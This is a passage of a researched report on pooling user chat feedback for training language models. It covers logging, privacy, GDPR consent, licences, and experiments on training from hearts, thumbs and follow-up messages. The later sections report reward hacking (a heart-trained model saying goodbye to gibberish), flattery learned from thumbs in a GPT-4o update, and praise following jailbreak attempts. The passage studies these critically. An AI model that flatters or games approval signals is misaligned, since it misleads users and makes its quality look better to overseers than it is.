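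An earlier version of the add-on sent contributions to a private waiting area for checks. The developers abandoned it because contributors couldn't see what had happened to their chats or link to them. The new version gives people visible credit but lacks that safeguard, so a contribution becomes public as soon as the user confirms it, before any reviewer has accepted it. ShareLM, by contrast, gives users a day to change their minds. The add-on is evidence that the mechanism works, but its developers have published no count of contributions, so it doesn't show whether people will use it.

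Open WebUI has turned to paying users for their conversations. Joining the waitlist for the scheme shares no conversations, according to Open WebUI's *Get paid for the AI work you have already done*. A buyer would describe the chats it wants, and Open WebUI would look for matching people on the list. They would see who wanted the data, for what purpose, for how long and at what price, and could then choose which conversations to share or decline. Contributors can also turn on ongoing sharing for work that fits a request.

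Paid requests appear not to have begun. When the company opened the list, it said requests would start once enough people had joined, and it gave no rates. The announcements from Open WebUI (2026) include nothing about a start, but the programme is in private beta, so a few buyers could be trialling it without publicity.

Even if it succeeds, the programme may do little for shared datasets. Open WebUI's offer to buyers, *Source real agent trajectories, on your spec*, sets the permitted uses separately for each request, including whether the buyer may pass the data on. There is no catalogue for others to browse, and buyers do not see one another's requests. A university could presumably ask for the right to publish and find contributors who agree, but a company would have no reason to ask. Data from an open-source interface could therefore end up in the kind of private collections that open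 developers already lack access to.

The offer also shows what buyers are likely to pay for. Open WebUI emphasises long pieces of real work in which a tool fails, the user corrects the model and the task either succeeds or doesn't. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer about baking bread would probably earn the user nothing. The most marketable records are also among the most sensitive, since a long debugging session or support conversation may involve an employer's code or a customer's problem. Approved organisations can also supply data, so someone other than the person who typed a conversation may decide to sell it.

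### Effort, control and volume

The routes that leave users the most control over each chat have mostly gathered the least data, or have published no figures at all:

| Route | What users do | Control over a chat before its release | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI's paid scheme | Read an offer and pick chats | Choice of each chat, or of ongoing sharing | None announced |
| Public AI's add-on | Confirm each chat | Preview and choice of licence | No figure |
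| ShareLM's plug-in | Install it once | 24 hours to delete, and a pause button | No figure |
| ShareGPT | Press a button for each chat | Choice of each chat | Over 400,000 conversations |
| compar:IA | Tick a box and vote | Mainly over what they type | Over 250,000 votes |
| WildChat | Agree to logging | Mainly over what they type | 1 million conversations, no votes |
| Arena | Accept terms and vote | Mainly over what they type | Over 82 million votes, few public |

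This pattern doesn't prove that control keeps people away, because Arena, compar:IA and WildChat also rewarded visitors right away with free answers from several models or from ChatGPT, while ShareLM and Public AI's add-on rely largely on goodwill. ShareGPT asked for more effort than ShareLM and still attracted many contributions, which suggests that effort is not the main obstacle. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these explanations, such as offering the same free model on two sites and giving users a delay and a delete button on only one.

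Giving users free access to models costs money for as long as collection continues, as does paying staff to check and publish the data. Arena covers its costs by selling evaluations, and compar:IA relies on state funding. A volunteer project that wants to match their volume needs a sponsor or an interface that people already use for their own reasons. Open WebUI is such an interface, and its installations already save the conversation with each rating.

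ShareLM's 24-hour delay gives users more control by allowing them time to reconsider, and those who are happy to share don't have to do anything. An arena could also hold new conversations for a day before adding them to its public dataset, and a university could do the same with ratings from its own server once its users had agreed to share them.

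## What must be logged and agreed before records are pooled?

A university that wants to publish ratings from its own server needs records detailed enough for other developers to train on, and the right to share them. Both are far easier to arrange when the ratings are collected, because nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded model setting a year later or ask an anonymous visitor for permission.

### A minimal record

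| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt and history | A reply to "make it shorter" makes no sense without the earlier text |
| Every candidate response and its position on the screen | DPO has no rejected answer, and nobody can check whether raters favoured the first column |
| Exact model version and host | Answers from before and after an update look like the work of one model |
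| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and sampling settings (which control how random its answers are) | A developer may credit the model for a good set-up |
| The judgment and its scale | A 1 could mean a thumbs up or the worst score out of 7 |
| Time | Old requests mix with current ones |
| Language | A developer who wants French data has to guess which records to keep |
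| Pseudonymous rater identifier (a code in place of a name) | One person's 500 ratings look like the views of 500 people |
| Consent and licence | Nobody can tell whether they may train on the record |

The unified format that Don-Yehiya and colleagues use for ShareLM has some of these fields. It records an identifier, the text and the name of the source dataset for each conversation. It also records the model's name, an anonymised user identifier, the time and details about the user, each only "if available". Another field holds the language, any feedback and whatever else the original project recorded. The format has no dedicated field for screen position, system prompt, sampling settings or consent. It is a sensible way to merge old datasets that recorded different things, but a new project that copied it would collect too little.

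Missing records can weaken later studies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how users react to refusals by finding near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then comparing how often the users wrote another message. The method works only if chance decides which users get a refusal. WildChat logged the exact model version and settings for every message, so Kireyev could confirm that at least 99.6% of the conversations with each model ran at the same settings, and could study three dated versions of GPT-4 separately. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from the group behind Chatbot Arena, came from a site where visitors could change the randomness with a slider. Nobody recorded their choices, so some of the differences between refused and answered prompts there could come from the slider. That dataset also lacks user identifiers, so Kireyev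 had to group the data by similar prompts instead of by user when estimating uncertainty.

Even a precise model name may not be enough, because two records with the same name can describe systems of different quality. On compar:IA, the French government's arena, open models at first ran without a system prompt, while commercial models usually came with their makers' default instructions. Termignon and colleagues think this may have disadvantaged the open models. They also warn that some hosting companies may run a compressed version of a model without disclosing it.

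Rater identifiers let a developer study how raters differ. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend DPO with a number θ for each rater, which measures how strongly that rater favours some feature unrelated to quality, such as length:

$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) + \theta_k\,(d_A - d_B)\big)$$

Here *d* is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A rater with a θ of 1 would pick the longer of two equally good answers about 73% of the time, and training would treat those choices as the rater's taste. The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, one of the few public preference datasets with rater identities. It has 30,847 judgments from 227 raters after ties are removed. The method undid about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary DPO caused.

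With rater identifiers, a developer can measure how much more one rater likes long answers than another does, but can't tell whether a preference that all raters share is a bias or good judgment. A developer who has decided that it is a bias can correct for it without identifiers by fitting a single θ to the whole group.

### Merging thumbs with comparisons

Suppose the university has 10,000 thumbs from its own server and wants to add 10,000 votes from an arena. Each kind of judgment converts only partly into the other:

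| Original judgment | As liked or disliked answers, for KTO | As a pair, for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A lone thumb | One answer, as it stands | None |
| One rater's thumbs up and thumbs down for two answers to the same prompt | Two answers, as they stand | One pair |
| "A is better" | A liked and B disliked, although both may be good or both bad | One pair |
| "Tie" | Unclear | None |
| "Both are bad" | Two disliked answers | None |

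Converting every record to KTO's format keeps the most data. It mislabels some answers, because the rejected answer in a close comparison may be excellent. KTO did well in tests on pairs split this way, so training apparently works despite a fair number of these errors.

A developer can also keep both kinds of judgment as they are and fit one set of scores to all of them. The comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model as before. For the thumbs, each rater *k* gets a threshold *t*, the score at which that rater is equally likely to click up or down:

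$$P(\text{thumbs up for } A \text{ from rater } k) = \sigma(r_A - t_k)$$

If the baker's favourite answer has a score of 1, a lenient rater with a threshold of 0 gives it a thumbs up 73% of the time, and a strict rater with a threshold of 2 does so 27% of the time. The two raters differ only in strictness, but a simple merge would make their ratings look like a disagreement about the answer. Estimating a threshold takes several ratings from the same person, so the identifier is also needed for this.

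This approach assumes that people apply the same standards when they rate as when they compare. Bansal and colleagues found frequent conflicts between the two, which makes that doubtful. compar:IA's leaderboard rests on a similar assumption, since it combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to single messages in one Bradley–Terry ranking. The merged dataset should keep each original judgment and its scale so that others can convert it differently.

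Two pools of raters may also have judged no pairs in common. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can be used to place raters' biases on one scale only if a chain of shared comparisons connects the raters. If nobody at the university judged the same pairs as anyone on the arena, a developer can't tell whether the university's raters like long answers more than the arena's visitors do. Asking people from both groups to judge some of the same pairs would fix this, and would cost little compared with collecting either dataset.

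Duplicates are a more ordinary problem. ShareLM already includes WildChat, so a developer who merges the two counts many conversations twice unless the source field gives them away. Automated traffic produces others. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, cleaned WildChat with rules that others could reuse:

- They kept only the first copy of any exact duplicate.
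- Where conversations shared only their first or last 50 characters and came from several users, they removed them all, because most turned out to be the work of bots.
- Where such conversations came from a single user, they kept the two earliest.

These rules suit prompts but would delete too much preference data. If two people compare the same two answers about bread, their votes are separate evidence, and deleting one would remove any disagreement between them, which a study of diversity needs. A preference record counts as a duplicate only if the text, the rater and the judgment all match.

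The number of ratings per person can vary widely. *WildChat* identifies users only by a scrambled version of their IP address, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that filtering out suspect addresses removed 3,099 of them along with 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 per address. Some of those addresses may belong to a whole school or office. Heavy users also change which tasks appear most common in a dataset. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found that writing stories was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat, but requests for explanations came first when the sample included only one conversation per address.

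The usual ways to limit the influence of prolific raters are to cap each person's ratings or give prolific raters a lower weight. If one enthusiast gives 200 ratings and 50 colleagues give four each, the enthusiast has half the influence on training. A cap of ten ratings per person reduces that share to about 5%. compar:IA's users have only short-term session identifiers, so nobody can apply such a cap across a person's visits.

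Models change too. If the university's thumbs ratings date from this year and the arena's votes from 2024, most of the models voted on have newer versions, and some may no longer be available. Merging the records by model name would combine an old version's results with its successor's. It is safer to treat each version as a separate model and to mark unknown versions as unknown. The old comparisons can still help train a reward model to predict what people like.

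### Personal information in the text

The conversation text is the most useful field for training and the hardest to make safe. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector of personal details on 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose creators had already run automatic software to remove such details. The detector still flagged something in over 70% of queries, though the rate was lower for some tasks, such as translation (48%) and code editing (16%). In a separate check, almost 15% of conversations touched on a sensitive matter that such detectors aren't built to find, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

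The 70% figure overstates the danger. Names and organisations made up most of it, and many of the names probably belonged to fictional characters. The detector also mistook snippets of code for web addresses. None of the strings it labelled as bank account numbers were correct, but most were access keys for online services, which are also sensitive. One string it labelled as a passport number was a real passport number. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the researchers alerted WildChat's creators, who then removed more.

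Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million private ChatGPT messages that paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated.

compar:IA and ShareLM deal with this in opposite ways. On compar:IA, a language model checks each conversation before publication. If it detects personal data, the team leaves out the whole conversation together with its votes and reactions, which removes about 5% of conversations. ShareLM's server runs a script that cuts out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details and keeps the rest. The researchers also ask contributors not to share such details in the first place, and they warn that nobody should assume that a shared text is fully anonymous.

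Suppose the baker mentions that the loaf was for Claire, who runs the only bakery in a small village and has just learned that she has coeliac disease. ShareLM's method would remove Claire's name and perhaps the village, but the bakery and the illness would stay, so a reader who knows the area might still recognise her. If the filter noticed the problem, compar:IA's method would protect Claire completely, but the dataset would lose a usable vote about bread. Termignon and colleagues chose this method because masking can miss details, distort the meaning or leave enough clues to identify someone.

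Dropping whole conversations probably changes the mix of tasks. Letters, job applications and translations of private documents contain more personal details than physics questions, so a strict filter removes more of them. compar:IA's users may already avoid such tasks because they know their prompts could become public. The 5% figure includes only the conversations the filter caught. The team offers a form where anyone can report one it missed.

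Recent work supports ShareLM's warning. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) masked names and other identifying terms in realistic invented interviews based on real people. At least one AI system could still identify the person in 85.3% of a sample of transcripts that had been identifiable before masking. Pham and colleagues tried to link anonymous chats to the same person's earlier ones. They linked at least one chat for up to about 10% of WildChat users, at a setting that also produced false matches for 10% of users who had no earlier chats on file. The rate was 50% to 75% for people who used coding assistants, though the test included only about 30 of them. Rewriting the text to hide each person's style made little difference.

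### Consent, withdrawal and deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; European Union, 2016) covers any information about a person whom someone could identify, directly or indirectly. A record that uses a code instead of a name is therefore still covered if someone could connect the code to the person.

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the controller and needs one of six legal grounds to use it. ShareLM, WildChat and compar:IA all ask for consent. Consent has to be free, specific and informed, and the person has to give it by a clear action. The controller must also be able to prove consent, so a shared dataset needs a record of which version of the terms each person accepted and when. A student who let the university log chats to keep a service running has not agreed to have them published or used in training. Sending the records to a host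 outside Europe requires a further safeguard, such as an official finding that the country protects data adequately or a set of standard contract terms.

A user's consent doesn't cover other people whose information appears in the conversation. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a business email that a user had pasted into WildChat, which included a contact's name and an agreed price. The contact may not have known that the email would end up in a public dataset.

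People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Earlier use of the data remains lawful, but the controller must erase them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. If it has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using them that the person wants the copies deleted. It must also inform everyone to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The duty to erase does not apply to research that erasure would seriously impair.

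These duties can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A publisher that makes everyone request access knows whom to contact, but compar:IA requires this on only one of its two download sites. ShareLM contributors who ask for a deletion must supply the random identifier that the plug-in gave them. Removing the plug-in doesn't delete chats already sent, and a contributor who removed it without saving the identifier could struggle to prove which chats to delete.

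A trained model is even harder to correct. Training on the baker's choice changes the same weights as training on everyone else's, so nobody can simply take that choice out. The sure way to remove its effect is to retrain the model without it, but people who have already downloaded the old weights would still have them.

The GDPR may apply to the model itself if someone could obtain personal data from it. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case. If a model does retain personal data, an organisation that deploys it should check that the developer didn't obtain the data unlawfully.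 This check matters for open models because the people who run them usually had no part in the training. If a developer trained on data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect later use of the model.

Consent may become less central. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would let developers use personal data to build and run AI without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many companies already rely on this ground, although its use for training is legally contested. Developers who rely on it must currently show that they need the data and that people's rights don't outweigh the developer's interest. The law has not changed yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The governments would keep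 the GDPR's definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so chat logs would remain covered.

Consent is a weaker basis for sharing chats when an employer runs the interface. According to the recitals of the EU regulation, consent isn't free if someone can't refuse without suffering for it, and it is a poor basis where there is a clear imbalance of power. An employee whose manager asks for permission to publish chats may not feel able to refuse, especially since Open WebUI's administrators can see who gave each rating. National laws and collective agreements can add rules for workplaces. The chats may also contain company secrets and customers' details, which the employee has no right to give away. An employer that wants to contribute would need to clear the business content itself and make sure that nobody loses anything by declining.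 Pupils whose teacher tells them to use an arena are in a similar position.

### Licences

Even when the people who typed the prompts have given permission, training on the answers may not be allowed, because many AI companies forbid customers to train other models on their models' answers. compar:IA publishes its datasets under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open licence, but Termignon and colleagues state that people may use answers from commercial models, and from some open-weight ones, only for analysis and evaluation.

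DPO needs the text of both answers, so one restricted answer makes the whole comparison unusable for training. Commercial models made up 29 of compar:IA's 104 models in February 2026. If every model were equally likely to appear, only about 52% of comparisons would include no commercial model, and restrictions on some open-weight models would lower the usable share further. The real share depends on how often each model appears. The same restriction would apply to a reward model trained on the votes, because it also learns from the text of the answers.

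ShareLM promises its contributors the most permissive licence each model allows, and it tells users to check the terms of every dataset in the collection. A single licence on a merged dataset can therefore mislead users. Attaching the licence to each answer is safer, because developers can then filter the records before training. The prompts are often free of these licence limits, so developers can still use them to collect new comparisons of an open model's answers.

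### Protecting raters and knowing who they are

Knowing whose preferences a dataset holds requires information about the raters, but each detail makes them easier to identify. To protect privacy, compar:IA collects no information on users' age, profession, education or location. As a result, Termignon and colleagues can't tell whether particular groups of users drive the differences between models, and they can't reweight the votes to match the French population. They are considering adding optional questions about users' backgrounds.

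ShareLM asks users optional questions about their age, country and gender, and gives each user a random code that stays the same across their conversations. The code helps researchers study how preferences differ between people. But if one conversation reveals who someone is, every other conversation under that code can be traced to them too.

Small groups make the problem worse. Forty countries, six age brackets and three gender options give 720 combinations. In a pool of 2,000 raters, the average combination would contain fewer than three people, and many would contain only one. Researchers studying diversity often most want to include the people in these small groups.

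Inferring users' missing details from their text can't replace asking for them. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated such details about themselves, then had a language model infer the details from the remaining messages. The model did well on countries overall, but it misclassified half of the women as men and correctly identified none of the users aged 45 or over. Labelling a dataset this way would misreport groups that are likely to be scarce. Correct guesses would also compromise users' privacy.

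*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) withheld its anonymised chats, although participants had agreed to share them, because details such as the year of a doctorate and the job that followed could identify someone without a name.

A publisher can reduce the conflict by releasing the conversations and votes openly and keeping facts about the raters in a separate file for researchers who sign an agreement. It could also use broad categories, such as regions instead of countries, or publish a weight for each vote that corrects for over-represented groups without giving the rater's age or gender.

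A project can also control what people write about. *ChatBench* (2025) had participants work through set test questions with a chatbot, and an automatic check flagged personal data from only 3 of 823 people. Raters who judge answers to prepared prompts reveal little about themselves in the text, so a project can publish more about who they are. But the project then learns what a varied group thinks of the researchers' questions, which may be quite different from the ones people ask on their own.

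## Does feedback from ordinary users improve a model?

Training on users' feedback can make people like a model's answers more without making them more accurate or useful. In live tests, this training has clearly raised approval. The evidence that it improves the answers is weaker, and most of it comes from users' follow-up messages rather than the icons they click.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on heart reactions that people leave on answers from Meta's AI chatbot. To leave a heart, a user must press and hold an answer and then pick the icon. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart.

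The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to users returning. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already enjoy the chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

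Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million answers, 100,000 of which users had marked with a heart. They trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them.

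Next, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three earned reward for helpfulness and safety, as predicted by reward models trained on paid annotators' comparisons. Only the weight on hearts differed. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
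|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is convincing. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may have sent many.

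Han and colleagues describe the largest fall in helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage means little here because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 implies a real but modest loss, with a rater choosing the original model's answer over the heart-trained model's about 56% of the time.

The heart-trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close the conversation. In the training data, users had often left a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said a warm goodbye to a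 user who had typed gibberish, then repeated it on every later turn. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting something that correlates with approval instead of giving a better answer.

Hearts were both the training target and the main measure of success in the live test, so the 28% rise can't show that users got better help. The reward model may be more useful for testing than for training. The reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which were trained directly to earn hearts. A developer could use such a model to spot an unpopular update before releasing it.

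### Why thumbs are a poor training target

A later Meta project reached a more cautious view. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained reward models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It decided against training the chat model directly on these predictions, for four reasons:

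- Users often withhold a thumbs up until the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over useful clarifying questions.
- Many thumbs come at the end of a chat, where compliments and good wishes are common. The reward model therefore learns to favour flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict thumbs by recognising the activity, without judging the answer at all.
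- The reward model pays too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation. If the baker was already delighted, even a poor last answer may get a high score.

The team gave these signals a smaller role. For each prompt, a model wrote several candidate responses, and the team kept the best one as a training example if its score was high enough. Predicted thumbs ratings and continuation only helped rank the candidates, while the main score came from comparisons by trained annotators. This limits reward hacking because the signals can only affect the choice among answers the model already writes, and can't keep pushing it towards stranger ones.

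Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. It is unknown how much of this came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because training relied mainly on annotators' comparisons. More engaging models are not necessarily more capable. A version from before the public launch scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68% for the Llama model it started from.

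The failure of version 12 shows that annotators' comparisons can mislead too. A reward model trained on conversations with the public predicted a 70.7% win rate for version 12, yet active users engaged 2.9% less. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, predicted only 43.7%. The team now treats a large gap between the two predictions, or a predicted win rate above 65%, as a warning that the model has learned to score well on the reward model instead of giving answers people prefer.

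### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

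The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

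The incident is weaker evidence against thumbs feedback than it may seem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test of the thumbs reward on its own, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. The company still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and it will then score better in a trial that counts the same ratings. A developer needs at least one test that doesn't depend on whether users liked the answer.

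### Complaints and corrections in the next message

Users rarely leave reactions, but they often respond to an answer in words. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used an AI model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of all messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, refinements and feedback made up 83% of messages. This category is broad, since "now make it shorter" could count as a refinement even if the first answer was fine. Still, these messages mostly show what users wanted changed, which can't be learned from a heart because it records only approval.

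In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. About two-thirds of the conversations came from an earlier set in which annotators had already found feedback, so the rate in ordinary chats may be lower.

Some of the praise would be harmful to train on, because users sometimes thanked the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people test models, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to break a model's safeguards. Prompts that led to praise were, on average, of lower quality than randomly chosen ones in that dataset, but of higher quality in WildChat, where more people were doing real tasks. A developer should therefore consider where praise came from before training on it.

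Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write replacements. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint, and in another it saw only the original request. For comparison, they also had it answer randomly chosen requests. They trained the small models on each set of new answers, and separately used KTO to encourage praised answers and discourage criticised ones. With WildChat data, the results were:

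| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

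MT-Bench consists of 80 short, two-part questions, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. Using the content of complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but worse results on WildBench than ignoring the complaints. Much of the improvement, especially for Mistral, came from copying a stronger model, since training on that model's new answers to random requests also helped a great deal.

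Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Detection errors may also have contributed. Their automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. The training data could therefore have been much noisier than the users' own messages.

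Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the way researchers score answers hides the value of feedback. In their test on real conversations, a large and a small model both fixed more problems when they saw the user's comment. The team then selected the cases where only the answer written with the comment fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge to compare it with the answer written without the comment. The judge chose the answer that fixed the problem in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The rest include ties as well as wrong choices.

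These percentages depend on the automatic check of which answers fixed the problem. On real conversations, its agreement with a human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the fixes that the judge missed may not have been fixes. The judge also had only the original request, which sometimes didn't show what the user wanted.

The results with planted errors are stronger. Their kappa was 0.81, and the judge still failed to choose the corrected answer in about 45% of the selected cases for the large model and 19% for the small one. It often favored improvements in style. This is good evidence that AI judges can overlook a correction, though the exact rate for real conversations is unknown.

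It doesn't overturn the training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training any model. A uniform bias against feedback would also have lowered the MT-Bench scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment, since the same AI judge scored both benchmarks. But a bias that grows with difficulty could explain the pattern. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the large model as the judge, it chose the corrected answer 88% of the time for problems it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time for problems it could fix only with feedback. A more direct test would be to have people compare how the trained models answer hard requests.

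In one test, the small model fixed 49% of the planted errors without feedback, 60% when told only that its answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when the solution was explained. A thumbs down is roughly like telling the model only that its answer was wrong, so adding an optional comment box could make the feedback much more useful.

### Learning from hindsight

Suppose the baker asks for a one-sentence explanation of the dense loaf, and the model begins a long list. The baker writes back, "One sentence, please." Most models would now give a shorter answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model to give the shorter answer in the first place. They call the method self-distillation. Distillation usually trains one model to copy another's probabilities, but here the model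 copies its own probabilities after it has read the user's reply. It works as follows:

1. Take the conversation up to the request, *x*, the answer, *y*, and the user's next message, *o*.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to write each token of the answer, given the conversation and the tokens before it.
3. Add the user's next message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide. Then calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new answer.
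4. Compare the two probabilities for each token.
5. Adjust the model so that, without seeing the next message, it becomes more likely to write tokens whose probability rose and less likely to write those whose probability fell.

The comparison in the fourth step gives each token *y_i* a value, called its advantage:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the model and *y_{<i}* is the earlier tokens of the answer. If the word that opens the long list has a probability of 0.30 before the baker's reply and 0.03 after it, its advantage is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes it less likely. A word whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40 has an advantage of about 1.4. If the probability doesn't change, the advantage is zero.

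Another way to describe the goal is as reducing the distance between the model's predictions without the message and its predictions with it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\;\big\|\;\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\Big)$$

The bar means that training holds the better-informed predictions fixed during each update, so only the predictions made without the message move.

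A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a whole answer, whereas this method produces a separate signal for every token. It needs no reward model, no pairs and no classifier to decide which messages are complaints. Not needing a classifier is useful because *WildReward* found that about 86% of neutral follow-ups in a WildChat sample were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages for the email were all close to zero, so the change of subject had almost no effect on training. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this in a small set of examples, which can't establish how often it holds in real conversations.

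For their main test, they used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback. Some 14,000 of them included a follow-up message, which gave about 50,000 examples. The table shows scores before and after training:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | Arena-Hard (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
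|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B after instruction tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B made the largest single gain, on AlpacaEval, but got worse at maths and coding. The two Olmo models improved only slightly on most tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model is already good at using a follow-up message.

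AI judges score AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so those results share the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues identified. IFEval and MMLU-Pro are more reliable because software can check the answers, and no model gained more than 1.3 points on either. The evidence that follow-up messages improve a model is fairly consistent, but the gains on the most reliable tests are small.

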